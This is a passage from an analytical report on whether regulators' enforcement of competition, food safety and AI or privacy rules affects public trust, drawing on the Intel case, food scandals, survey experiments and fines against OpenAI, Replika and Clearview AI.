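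No published study appears to compare countries' competition enforcement with public trust in the authorities responsible. The nearest evidence is about attitudes to price-fixing itself. *Survey of Public Attitudes to Price Fixing* found similar opinions in Britain, Germany, Italy and the United States despite different levels of enforcement. People in all four countries saw price-fixing as less serious than traditional crime. The EU-funded project PROTRUST, described in CORDIS's *Public Trust in Contemporary Europe*, combines media analysis and experiments to examine how political conflict over EU competition cases affects trust in the Commission and in large digital companies.

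Competition enforcement has some of the richest case records, but nobody has collected matching data on public trust, so researchers can't yet test directly whether the two are related. The missing study is not evidence that they are unrelated. Adding one trust question to the next Eurobarometer on competition would provide the missing data for 27 countries.

### Intel: 22% of a record fine

Even with a perfect survey, researchers would have to decide which fines to count. In May 2009 the European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion, the Commission's largest competition fine at the time. It objected mainly to rebates that Intel gave computer makers such as Dell and HP if they bought all or nearly all of their processors from Intel. It also objected to Intel's payments for delaying or restricting products that used chips from its rival AMD.

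The rebate case depended on whether an equally efficient rival could have matched Intel's offer. Suppose a computer maker buys 100 chips at $100 each and gets 10% off the entire order if it buys only from Intel, so it pays $9,000. If it bought ten chips from a rival, it would pay Intel the full price of $9,000 for the other 90, so the rival would have to give its ten chips away. If the maker could move 40 chips to the rival, it would pay Intel $6,000 for the other 60, and the rival could charge up to $75 each. A rival whose chips cost $60 to make could therefore compete for 40 chips but not for ten.

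The outcome therefore depends on how many chips the customer could realistically have moved. In January 2022 the EU's General Court found errors in the Commission's analysis, including its estimate of the share Dell could have moved, and annulled the whole fine. The Court of Justice rejected the Commission's appeal in October 2024. By then the Commission had imposed a new fine of €376 million for the payments aimed at AMD's products, a finding the courts had not overturned. In December 2025, more than 16 years after the first decision, the General Court cut the new fine to about €237 million, 22% of the annulled fine.

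Courts also reduce or annul fines imposed by national authorities. Mondaq's *Cartel Intel* reports that a German court sharply reduced fines in an aluminium forging case, and that Spain's National Court annulled major fines on tobacco companies because the Spanish authority had not proved that the companies' exchange of information harmed competition.

Few people who heard about Intel's fine in 2009 will have followed the case to 2025. If the announcement made them trust the Commission more, the annulment probably did little to reverse that. Someone who did follow the case could reasonably think less of the Commission's ability and more of the legal system that checked its work. A study that used only announced fines would miss both of these changes in opinion.

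### Trust in food authorities

The EU surveyed people about food risks in 2005, 2010, 2019, 2022 and 2025, according to Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2025). The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, requested the 2025 survey. Interviewers spoke to 26,370 people in the 27 member states between 26 March and 22 April 2025 (EFSA, *2025 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU*). Pew was finishing its European interviews on AI in the same weeks.

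About 70% of respondents trusted national authorities as a source of information on food risks and 69% trusted EU institutions, according to the testing company AGROLAB. Both figures were slightly higher than in 2022. More respondents trusted doctors (90%) and scientists at universities and public agencies (84%).

The question is about information, not enforcement. Someone may believe a national agency's warning about salmonella in eggs and still think the agency inspects too few farms. The figure can't be compared directly with Pew's, which measures trust in a country to control a risk, a harder task than describing one.

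Trust changed by different amounts in different places. In Luxembourg, trust in national authorities rose by 7% and trust in EU institutions by 10% between 2022 and 2025, according to Chronicle.lu's *Eurobarometer 2025, Food Safety in the EU*. EFSA's *More and more Europeans know how EU food safety works* reports significant differences between countries in many of the survey's results. Trust also varied widely between countries in TiGRE's citizen survey, which asked about the food regulator itself.

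Knowledge of the system grew over the same three years. EFSA reports that 79% of people now agree that regulations make sure their food is safe, up six points, and that 68% agree that the EU has a separate institution for scientific advice, up seven. EFSA was running information campaigns in this period, so publicity may explain some of the rise in trust. Better food control may also explain some of it. The survey alone can't separate the two effects, because it gives one national average per question and no information about inspections.

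### Why more alerts can mean better detection

Three kinds of official record could show what food regulators do. EU countries must report their official controls, such as inspections and tests, and the violations they find. They also report outbreaks of foodborne illness and warn each other about dangerous products through the Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed.

Germany and the Netherlands regularly send some of the largest numbers of alerts, and both rank high in Pew's survey on trust in their own country to regulate AI. Their alert counts are probably high because food enters the EU through Rotterdam and Hamburg, where inspectors test it on behalf of buyers all over Europe. Many alerts concern products from other countries and contain no information about local farms, so the comparison is not good evidence that people trust regulators more where food is more dangerous.

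A made-up example shows how alert totals can mislead. Country A imports 10,000 consignments a year, of which 2% are contaminated, and its inspectors test one in ten. They find 20 contaminated consignments and miss 180. Country B also imports 10,000, of which 4% are contaminated, but its inspectors test only one in a hundred. They find four and miss 396. Country A has five times as many alerts, but less than half as much contaminated food on its shelves.

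Outbreak figures have the same problem, because an illness enters the statistics only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor takes a sample and the laboratory reports the result. If 10,000 people fall ill in one country, a fifth see a doctor, doctors take samples from half of these and laboratories report 80% of the samples, the country records 800 cases. If 20,000 people fall ill in another country, but only a tenth see a doctor, doctors sample a fifth of these and laboratories report half of the samples, that country records 200. France regularly reports more food-borne outbreaks than any other EU country, probably in part because its reporting is thorough.

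Inspection results can mislead too. An agency that inspects the restaurants it suspects most will find violations in a higher share of its visits than one that picks restaurants at random, so better targeting makes its figures look worse. To compare countries fairly, researchers would need to test randomly chosen products with the same methods and in the same period, which seldom happens outside a crisis.

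### Mad cow disease and the Food Standards Agency

A crisis lets researchers compare the same country before and after an event. British vets identified mad cow disease, or BSE, in 1986. In 1988 the government banned the feed that spread it, and in 1989 it banned brain, spinal cord and other risky organs from human food. For years slaughterhouses did not remove these parts properly, and inspectors did too little about it. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras to show that beef was safe.

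Enforcement improved in 1995, when a national Meat Hygiene Service took over inspection from local councils. On 20 March 1996 ministers announced that BSE had probably caused a new, fatal brain disease in people. Beef sales fell sharply and the EU banned exports of British beef. A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips later concluded that the crisis had also destroyed confidence in what the government said about risk.

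Trust held up while inspection was poor and collapsed after inspection had improved, because that was when people found out, and years of reassurance made the discovery worse. If trust had followed enforcement, it would have fallen in the early 1990s and started to recover in 1995.

The government responded by creating the Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000. The Ministry of Agriculture, which also promoted farmers' interests, had previously handled food safety. The new agency had its own board, met in public and could publish its advice to ministers. It also began surveying consumers every year, and the surveys recorded growing confidence in its early years. They can't show how much trust people lost in the crisis, because they started four years after it.

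They also can't show that openness restored trust. New BSE cases had fallen from about 37,000 in 1992 to fewer than 2,000 in 2000, so the danger was already receding when the agency started work. Separating the regulator from the industry's sponsor may have helped people trust it, but it is just as plausible that people relaxed as fewer cattle fell ill.

### The horsemeat scandal

In January 2013 the Food Safety Authority of Ireland announced that it had found horse DNA in supermarket beef burgers. One burger sold by Tesco contained horse meat equal to 29% of its beef content. Investigators soon found ready meals in several countries in which the meat was mostly or entirely horse. The European Commission then had member states carry out 4,144 tests for horse DNA, and 193 (4.7%) were positive.

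Official records contained almost no sign of the fraud before that January because few authorities were looking for it. The Irish regulator discovered it through its own testing, which was a success for enforcement, but the headlines were about food that nobody had checked.

British regulators came out of the horsemeat scandal worse. In 2010 the government had moved responsibility for food labelling and composition in England from the Food Standards Agency to the environment ministry, and councils had been cutting back on sampling. In March 2013 the consumer group Which? reported that confidence in the food industry had fallen by about a quarter. A matching figure for the regulator would be more useful here, since people can lose confidence in food companies without blaming the agency that exposed the problem.

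The government then commissioned a review from Chris Elliott, a professor of food safety, and set up a National Food Crime Unit inside the Food Standards Agency. It is hard to credit these steps with any recovery in confidence, because the fraud caused no known illness and the story left the news within months, long before the new unit began work.

### Melamine in Chinese milk

China's scandal in 2008 was far more serious. Suppliers had watered down milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical, to hide it. The standard test didn't measure protein directly. It measured nitrogen and multiplied the result by 6.38 to estimate the protein in milk. Melamine is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so each gram counted as more than four grams of protein:

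0.667 × 6.38 ≈ 4.3

Diluted milk therefore passed inspection. Sanlu, the dairy company at the centre of the scandal, also held a government exemption from routine inspections. About 300,000 babies fell ill and six died. When officials finally tested baby formula across the country, they found melamine in products from 22 of 109 companies.

In response, the head of the national inspection agency resigned, and the government abolished the inspection exemptions. Courts sentenced Sanlu's chairwoman to life in prison, and China executed two people who had made or sold the contaminated ingredients. A new Food Safety Law took effect in 2009.

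Public worry still grew. In Pew's polls, the share of Chinese people who called food safety a very big problem rose from 12% in the spring of 2008, before the scandal broke, to 41% in 2012. Other food scandals followed in those years, so melamine wasn't the only cause. Distrustful parents bought so much foreign formula in Hong Kong that in 2013 the city limited travellers to two tins each.

Recovery took about a decade. China required companies to register every formula recipe, and Chinese brands gradually regained much of the market they had lost. The case is strong evidence that heavy punishment does not restore trust quickly. It is weaker evidence about trust in regulators, because Pew asked how big the problem was, and people can see a big problem while trusting the authorities dealing with it.

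### Sixty people talk about food regulators

These crises show when trust fell, but not what people considered when deciding whether to trust a regulator. *Citizen perceptions of regulatory instruments and enforcement styles* (Aleksovska, Grimmelikhuijsen and van Erp, 2023) reports on focus groups designed to find out. The TiGRE project held 12 of them between June and December 2022, two in each of the six countries where it had surveyed citizens. In each country, one group consisted of students and the other of university support staff. Sixty people took part in total.

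Participants first wrote down three to five qualities of a trustworthy regulator and discussed them. Moderators then introduced the national food regulator and asked how trustworthy it was. After a break, the groups considered a fictional vegetable grower that had used too much of a toxic pesticide for four months because it hadn't trained its staff. They later learned that the grower had known about the problem for at least three months.

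Participants in all six countries raised transparency, expertise and integrity, but they meant different things by transparency. Belgians wanted fast, clear information in a crisis. Dutch participants wanted the regulator to publicise what goes well, so that scandals don't dominate the news. Norwegians wanted the regulator to be open about its own mistakes.

Some participants raised enforcement in the open discussion. Aleksovska and colleagues conclude that enforcement style did not come up, which is true only of style in the strict sense. Several Belgians listed sanctions among the marks of a trustworthy regulator. Israeli students said that a regulator needs "teeth", so that people know its silence means everything is fine and not that nobody is checking. Dutch staff wanted inspectors who know where to look.

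Almost all participants trusted the food regulator despite knowing little about it. Average self-rated knowledge ranged from 9 out of 100 in Israel to 36 in Denmark, and only one participant, a Dane, had ever contacted the regulator. Some Israelis said they trusted it because they ate the food without getting ill. One student checked only the date on the packet. Judging the regulator by whether people get ill works poorly for slow harms, as with British beef before 1996, which people also ate without getting ill at first.

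All the Belgian participants knew about the salmonella in Ferrero chocolate a few months earlier, but both groups still rated their food agency highly and thought it had acted quickly and well in recent crises. Like the Chinese and British cases, this suggests that a scandal damages trust in a regulator most when the regulator seems to have missed or hidden the danger. However, the Belgians already had high trust in government, which may be why they judged the agency's response so kindly.

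The clearest sign that enforcement records can build trust came from Denmark and Norway, where restaurants must display their latest inspection result with a smiley or a sad face. All the Danish participants knew the scheme, and both Norwegian groups praised it. One Dane thought that all the checks and labels might increase her general trust in the regulator. The scheme works where annual reports don't because customers see that an inspector came and what the inspector found while they are deciding where to eat, without having to look for it.

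Participants agreed much less about the pesticide case. Most wanted the regulator to first recall the vegetables and warn the public. After that, Dutch, Danish and German participants leaned towards helping the grower fix the problem, especially if it was a first mistake, while some Israelis wanted punishment whatever the circumstances. Nearly every group asked for more information about the danger and the grower's intentions before judging the regulator. A Danish participant said that a strict response "maintains the level of trust I already had" without strengthening it.

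Some Belgian participants thought a mere warning for a serious violation could damage trust. Others said they trusted the government so much that, if the agency only issued a warning, a warning was probably right. Norwegian staff also said the agency would know best. Their trust, like that of the second group of Belgians, came before their judgement about enforcement, as Van de Walle and Bouckaert suspected it might.

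The groups had only three to nine people each and were far from typical. Most participants were women, all studied or worked at a university, and the Dutch students, who were studying public administration, admitted that they might be biased towards trusting government. People with bad experiences of the state were probably missing. Still, the groups showed no clear preference, and van Erp's *Citizen perceptions of regulatory enforcement styles* reports more overlap than difference between the countries, although their average trust in the food regulator differs by more than a point on a seven-point scale. If people in the Netherlands and Israel want much the same things from a regulator, differences in what they want can't explain why the Dutch trust theirs more.

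## Experiments: how people respond when shown enforcement

The focus groups had too few people, and too many from universities, to show how the wider public reacts to a regulator's decisions. Survey experiments, which randomly assign people to read different texts, can reach thousands, but such research is scarce. Feldman (2025) notes in *Regulatory Design, Trust, and Voluntary Compliance* that scholars have studied how regulation affects trust far less than how trust affects regulation.

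### Three violations, nine versions

The most direct test is a six-country experiment that Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues ran in 2021. Each participant read three short invented stories in random order. The food story was about a vegetable grower and a pesticide, and the data protection story was about a hospital with an insecure server. In the finance story, a bank relied on inaccurate software to flag suspicious transactions, and criminals laundered money through its accounts.

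The research teams first proposed issues that people in their own countries would recognise, often from past scandals, and narrowed them down to three stories per field. About 100 people in each country then rated all nine stories. The researchers kept those that people in every country found important, and about equally so.

The story then described the regulator's response, using the national agency's real name. The agency read the rules flexibly or strictly, issued a formal warning or a high fine, and either heard the organisation first or did not, which made eight versions. A control group read about the violation and the agency's task but not its response. Participants were randomly assigned a version separately for each story, so the same person could read about a fine for the grower and a warning for the bank.

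After each story, participants rated the agency on the seven-point scale that combines competence, concern for the public interest and honesty. Questions at the end showed that participants in all six countries had noticed the differences between the versions. The researchers dropped 283 people who finished the survey in 90 seconds or less, but including them would not have changed the results much.

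### What a fine adds to trust

Reading about the regulator's response made no clear difference. Participants who read about it scored 0.05 points higher than the control group on the seven-point scale (p = .11). The confidence interval runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.11, so any true effect is probably no more than about a tenth of a point.

Style mattered slightly more. The table shows how many points each choice added to trust, compared with its milder or less accommodating alternative.

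| Points added to trust (scale of 1 to 7) | All fields | Food safety | Finance | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High fine instead of a warning | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Strict instead of flexible reading of the rules | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Hearing the organisation before deciding | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

A gain of 0.14 points is equivalent to one reader in seven raising their score by a point while everyone else's stayed the same. It is about a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers typically differ. A randomly chosen reader of the fine version would report more trust than a randomly chosen reader of the warning version about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

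Nationality mattered much more than enforcement style. Dutch participants scored 0.88 points higher on trust than Israelis, after allowing for the version they had read. An agency that switched from flexible to strict and from warnings to high fines would gain about 0.27 points, less than a third of that gap. Country, field and enforcement style together explained 6% of the variation in trust.

High fines helped least in data protection, the field closest to AI. The gain there was 0.07 points, just short of statistical significance (p = .06). Some respondents may have thought that a heavy fine on a hospital would take money from its patients, though they weren't asked about this.

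### The exceptions by country

In most combinations of country and field, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. This table lists the effects within single countries that were statistically significant by the usual standard.

| | Reading about any response | Strict reading | High fine | Hearing the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety | None | Higher in Denmark, Israel | Higher in Germany, Israel | Lower in Denmark |
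| Finance | Higher in Germany | None | Higher in Denmark, Netherlands, Norway | Higher in Norway |
| Data protection | Higher in Israel, lower in Norway | Higher in Israel, Netherlands | Higher in Norway | Higher in Germany, lower in Israel |

Four comparisons in each of three fields and six countries made 72 tests, and 17 showed an effect. Chance alone would produce three or four, so some of the effects are probably real. But they follow no clear pattern. Belgium had none, and hearing the organisation raised trust in two cases and lowered it in two.

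In Norway, people who read how the data protection authority responded to the hospital's breach trusted the authority less than people who read only about the breach. Among those who read about a response, trust was higher if the authority had imposed a high fine. People who read only about the breach may have assumed that the authority would deal firmly with the hospital, while those who read that it gave only a warning may have been disappointed. If so, news of enforcement can lower trust in regulators where people already expect a lot from them.

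### Why the effect may be small

Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest several reasons why showing people enforcement may have little measurable effect on their trust in a regulator. That trust may depend largely on how readily they trust other people, which one story won't change. They may also care more about an agency's independence and openness than about how it punishes. And they may form their impression of an agency over many decisions, each with an effect too small for an experiment to detect.

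The researchers also suspect that trust was already too high in most countries for enforcement to raise it much. Most average scores were between 4 and 5 out of 7, which they regard as about as good as regulators can expect. They point to Israel, where trust was lowest and the effects were strongest. But the evidence is mixed. High fines raised trust in two fields in Norway, where trust was among the highest, and had no clear effect in any field in Belgium, where trust was lower. In principle, a score of 5 could also still rise by two points.

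The stories may have limited the effect. All three described negligence, while criminologists link the desire for retribution to deliberate wrongdoing. People may want a regulator to be gentle with a first mistake and harsh with a company that knowingly endangers its customers. Focus group participants asked about the grower's intentions before judging the regulator's response. An experiment that varied the punishment but not the offence could not detect whether people wanted the punishment to fit the offence.

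### What one story cannot show

Participants read about one decision per agency and answered immediately, so the results can't show whether ten fines over five years would have a larger effect than one, or whether a gain of 0.14 points would last a week. Feldman similarly complains that most regulatory research leaves out long-term effects.

The experiment also made sure that everyone read the news. If only one person in five heard about a real fine, as in the earlier worked example, a gain of 0.14 points among those people would raise the national average by about 0.03.

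The control group also read about the violation, so the comparison measures the effect of the agency's response but not of learning that a company broke the law. In real life, people often learn about both from the same headline, and news of the violation could lower trust by more than news of the response raises it.

All six countries are wealthy democracies with established regulators, and the participants came from online survey panels. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues call for the same test in countries with weaker institutions. Greece, where few people trust the state to regulate AI, would be an obvious candidate. If enforcement style matters most where trust is low, as the Israeli results suggest, a Greek sample might show larger effects.

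Judging by these results, a regulator in a high-trust country seems to risk little public trust if it prefers to warn and advise companies because it thinks they will then comply more willingly.

### Studies that found larger effects

An earlier Dutch experiment found a larger gain in trust from telling people about enforcement. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (*Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*) randomly assigned 1,546 people to read about the Dutch regulator for financial markets, education or health care. A control group read only a general description of the agency. The other groups also read that an organisation had broken the rules, that the agency had given it a year to improve, and that the agency had then imposed a sanction. One of these groups learned only what the agency had decided, while the others also learned how it had decided,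 why, or both.

The groups that read about the decisions trusted the agency more than the control group did. The published statistics imply a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations, more than three times the effect of a high fine in the six-country experiment. But what people had read explained only about 2% of the variation in trust.

The difference can't be due to the Dutch public, because Dutch participants in the six-country experiment showed no clear gain from reading about a response in any field. It may come from the control groups. The control group in the Dutch study read about no case, so the comparison captures every effect of reading a story, including feeling more familiar with the agency. The Dutch story was also fuller, with a regulator that set a deadline, checked again and acted. This persistence may have impressed readers more than any single decision would.

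People agreed more with the sanction than with the second chance, except in education, where they accepted both about equally, perhaps because a heavy fine on a school would hurt its pupils. This supports the idea that the public prefers firmness, but the sanction always came after the second chance had failed, so readers who approved of it may still dislike punishment for a first offence. The experiment also doesn't show whether the sanction or the second chance raised trust, because participants reported their trust only before reading the story and after reading about both decisions.

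Explaining the reasons for a decision raised trust more than other kinds of information did, but only for the education inspectorate. No kind of information had a clear effect on trust in the financial regulator, which was also the least familiar of the three agencies. Only 28% of participants said they had a reasonably good idea of what it did, compared with 59% for the education inspectorate. The researchers suggest it is harder to make people feel close to an agency in an abstract, technical field. AI regulators are new and work in a technical field, so they may face the same difficulty.

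Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020), in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, reported two survey experiments on government transparency in general, and the results contradicted their expectations. They concluded that the popular belief that transparency builds trust needs more critical examination.

### Trust in the regulator and trust in the company

Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues also expected reading about enforcement to raise trust because of a 2022 study by Maman, Feldman and Levi-Faur. They cite it as evidence that people trust more when they learn what a regulator can enforce, but it measured trust in a company, not in its regulator. Its two survey experiments, with 1,195 people, described different ways of regulating a financial technology firm, from traditional state control to schemes that rely more on the industry itself.

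People trusted the firm less when it was under something other than traditional state regulation. However, when trust in the regulator was high, trust in the firm rose even if the regulator relied on the firm's own pledges. This suggests that a regulator can be less strict without driving customers away, but only if people already trust the regulator.

*Do Regulators' Democratic Qualities increase Willingness to Trust Companies?* (Maman, 2022) tested how a regulator's conduct affects trust in a company. The 1,984 participants considered an invented app that needed full access to their financial data. Of the regulator's four possible democratic qualities, only inclusiveness directly raised trust in the company. When the regulator had all four, people trusted it more, which in turn raised their trust in the company.

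*Regulators as guardians of trust*, an experiment with 5,303 people, found that publishing information about companies modestly increased trust in the regulated sectors, though the effect depended on the circumstances.

These results matter to governments that regulate AI partly to encourage people to use it. They are weaker evidence on whether enforcement makes people trust the regulator. Someone might download an app because a strict agency supervises it and still think the agency is slow or politically biased.

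### How officials and companies react to performance

People who work with regulators respond much more strongly to news about performance. In *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?*, Kappler, Verhoest and colleagues ran an experiment with 752 members of parliament and senior people in ministries, agencies, companies and interest groups. Participants came from the fields of food safety, finance and data protection in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain.

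Participants read about an invented energy regulator, so that nobody would be judging an agency they dealt with. An independent committee had criticised the regulator for failing to recruit qualified staff, for irregularities in its purchasing and for poor decisions. Participants then read that the committee had reviewed it again a few years later and found either improvement or no improvement. Half of the participants were told it was an EU agency, and half were told it was a national one.

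On an eleven-point scale, average trust was 6.32 if the regulator had improved and 5.18 if it hadn't. The gap of 1.14 points is about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly six times the effect a high fine had on citizens. Trust did not clearly differ between EU and national agencies (5.68 against 5.84). Participants from companies and their associations trusted the regulator about half a point less than the others, but improvement raised trust equally in both groups.

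Insiders may care more than citizens about how well an agency works, but the two experiments also gave people very different information. Citizens read about one decision and had to work out what it meant about the agency, while insiders read an independent committee's verdict on the whole organisation. Citizens might react just as strongly to such a verdict. Testing that would require giving both groups the same text.

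The committee also criticized the agency for applying the rules too strictly, without considering differences between companies, so "improvement" didn't mean tougher enforcement. Insiders who trusted the improved regulator more may have been glad that it had become more flexible. The experiment is good evidence that performance affects insiders' trust, but it doesn't provide evidence that they want more fines.

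If the finding about EU and national regulators holds for AI, companies and officials would judge the AI Office and the national authorities by how well each works. But the experiment's text mentioned the level of government only at the start and then described performance in detail. Kappler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have hidden a real effect of the level of government.

### When the regulator itself has failed

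In the experiments on enforcement style, the company was at fault. *Damage control* (Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the news is about the regulator's own failure. Between April and June 2022, 1,568 Danes each read two invented reports about poisoned broccoli, patient data stolen from a hospital, or a bank that overcharged its customers. Most versions blamed the regulator for doing too little, but some versions of the bank story blamed it for regulating too much.

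Depending on the version, the regulator then refused to comment, blamed a lack of resources, said it had worked within acceptable standards, apologised, or accepted responsibility and said it had assigned more staff. In the control version, nobody asked the regulator for a comment. Maggetti and colleagues report the average trust after each response.

| Average trust in the regulator (1 to 7) | Food safety | Data protection | Finance |
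|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked for a comment | 3.92 | 3.29 | 3.40 |
| Refused to comment | 3.56 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Blamed a lack of resources | 3.76 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Said it had met acceptable standards | 4.08 | 3.52 | 3.69 |
| Apologised | 4.00 | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Accepted responsibility and added staff | 4.06 | 3.83 | 3.66 |

Silence did worst in all three fields, and Maggetti and colleagues call it the least effective strategy. But it was clearly worse than only some of the other responses, and only when the regulator had done too little. When the complaint was about too much regulation, no response did clearly better than any other. Silence was never clearly worse than the control version, in which nobody had asked the regulator to comment.

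The agency's best responses were to defend its standards and to offer a plan for putting things right. Aleksovska and colleagues had expected admitting responsibility to matter most, but it did not clearly beat admitting only that there was a problem. After failing to stop people eating poisoned broccoli, an agency that said it had acted within acceptable standards did about as well as one that apologised.

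Communication had a larger effect in this experiment than punishment had in the six-country experiment. In data protection, accepting responsibility and adding staff scored 0.62 points higher than silence, more than four times the effect of a high fine. Much of that difference arose because refusing to answer lowered the score. In food safety, the same response scored only 0.14 points higher than the control version.

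A regulator can therefore gain some trust through communication alone, at least for the duration of a survey. Participants could not check whether the extra staff existed or did any good. In food safety and data protection, the regulator's choice of response affected how people rated its honesty and concern for the public, but not its competence.

The failure probably affected trust more than the response did. Danes in the six-country experiment a year earlier had given their regulators average scores of 4.58 to 4.79. Regulators in the control versions of the 2022 stories scored 0.9 to 1.5 points lower. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different samples and stories, and the second did not measure trust beforehand. But it suggests that one report of a regulator's failure can lower trust several times as much as a high fine can raise it.

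Early disclosure may also help regulators keep trust. Aleksovska and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a regulator lost less trust if it disclosed its failure in a press release before the bad coverage appeared.

### Whether a new law builds trust

The GDPR let researchers study whether a new law raised trust in the organisations it covers. A German online survey questioned 2,095 people in April 2018, a month before the law applied, and about as many again in July and October, according to *Trust, Privacy & Data Sharing*, a published description of the data. About 1,270 people answered all three times. The survey asked how much people trusted Google, Facebook, the federal statistics office and university researchers to protect personal data.

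In an experiment within the October survey, some people read excerpts from the GDPR and others read about airline passengers' rights. Both groups then answered the trust questions about Google and Facebook again. Neither the experiment nor the comparison over time supported the idea that the GDPR had increased trust.

Many people knew little about the GDPR. Across the three rounds, about 61% of answers to the awareness question were "yes", but a third of those who said yes could not describe anything of substance in the law. Knowing about the GDPR had no stronger effect among people who owned many digital devices, a rough sign of digital skill, than among those who owned few.

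In March 2018, just before the first round, news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. Trust in April may therefore have been unusually low, which should have made a later rise easier to find. But the last round came only five months after the law took effect, when data protection authorities had little time to enforce it. The study tests whether passing a law builds trust in companies, and it can't show the effect of years of fines. Any early survey on the EU AI Act would have the same limit.

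In an experiment reported in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted a police algorithm's recommendations more when they came with an explanation, whatever kind it was. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the effort of explaining. If so, an AI regulator that published reasons for its decisions could gain trust even from readers who couldn't judge whether the reasons were good.

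## Case reports: what AI regulators have enforced so far

Participants in the experiments rated a regulator after reading about one of its decisions, but the people Pew interviewed between January and April 2025 had very few decisions on AI to go by. The AI Act's first rules, which ban uses such as scoring people on their social behaviour, took effect on 2 February 2025, but no authority could fine anyone for breaking them until that August. At the time of the interviews, most enforcement had been in privacy cases, many of them concerning one American company.

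### Italy against ChatGPT and Replika

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, given people a form to opt out of having their data used for training, and begun asking new users to confirm their age.

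The Garante issued the €15 million fine in November 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had failed to report a data breach and had not checked users' ages properly. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period. The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, cancelling both the fine and the campaign order. Unless a higher court restores them, the temporary order of 2023 will have changed ChatGPT more than the fine did.

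The Garante has also lost its leading role on ChatGPT. OpenAI set up its European headquarters in Ireland in February 2024, so the Irish authority now leads on cross-border complaints. That authority has collected very little of its largest fines.

Replika is a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. In February 2023 the Garante ordered its maker, the Californian company Luka, to stop processing Italians' data because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a legal basis, informing users poorly and failing to keep minors out. By then Luka had added an age check at sign-up, but the Garante found it inadequate. Neither side appears to have said publicly whether Luka has paid. The Garante announced the fine in May 2025, after Pew had finished its European interviews, so the fine can't have affected Italians'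 answers.

In January 2025, as Pew's survey began, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Few countries' regulators had acted against AI companies so often, yet among the nine EU members in the survey, only Greeks had less trust than Italians in their own country to regulate AI.

### Four countries fine the same company

Clearview AI, based in New York, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a search engine that it sells to police forces. Data protection authorities in four of Pew's nine EU countries fined it for much the same conduct. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order to stop, and the Netherlands imposed a €30.5 million fine in 2024. The fines total nearly €96 million.

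Enforcement was nearly the same in these cases, since all four countries fined the same company similar amounts for the same offence. Yet Dutch people trusted their country to regulate AI far more than the French, Italians or Greeks trusted theirs. The Dutch fine was the largest, but the extra €10.5 million is unlikely to explain the lead over Greece, because probably few people in any of the four countries have heard of the case.

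None of the four authorities has reported receiving any money. Clearview has no office in the EU, says it has no customers there, and denies that the GDPR applies to it. Clearview didn't object to the Dutch decision, so it can no longer appeal, according to the Dutch authority. The authority also said it was considering whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria. Australia's privacy commissioner also found against Clearview in 2021 and ordered it to delete Australians' images, but decided in 2024 that pursuing it further was not worth the resources.

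Regulators got further in cases against organisations in their own countries. In 2021 the Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona paid €2.5 million over facial recognition cameras meant to spot people with court orders barring them from its shops, and ended the trial. Hungary's authority fined a bank 250 million forints (roughly €650,000) in 2022 for using software to judge callers' emotions, and ordered it to stop. Sweden's authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in 2021 after officers used Clearview without authorisation, and ordered staff training. The Dutch authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawfully using childcare benefit applicants' nationality, including in a system that scored applicants for risk.

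These organisations all had premises, budgets and reputations in the country that fined them. Whether an AI fine had any effect seems to have depended at least as much on where the offender was based as on how tough the regulator was.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office can cut foreign companies off from a market they want, which the privacy authorities could not do to Clearview. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the office's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

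For a year from August 2025, the makers of general-purpose AI models had duties under the AI Act that the Commission could not yet enforce, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative. But in March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger companies had hesitated to share information, including a summary of their training data that the Act already required, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*.

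Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

€15 million / 0.03 = €500 million

A company with sales of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. For a start-up with sales of €10 million, the €15 million limit is more than a year's sales.

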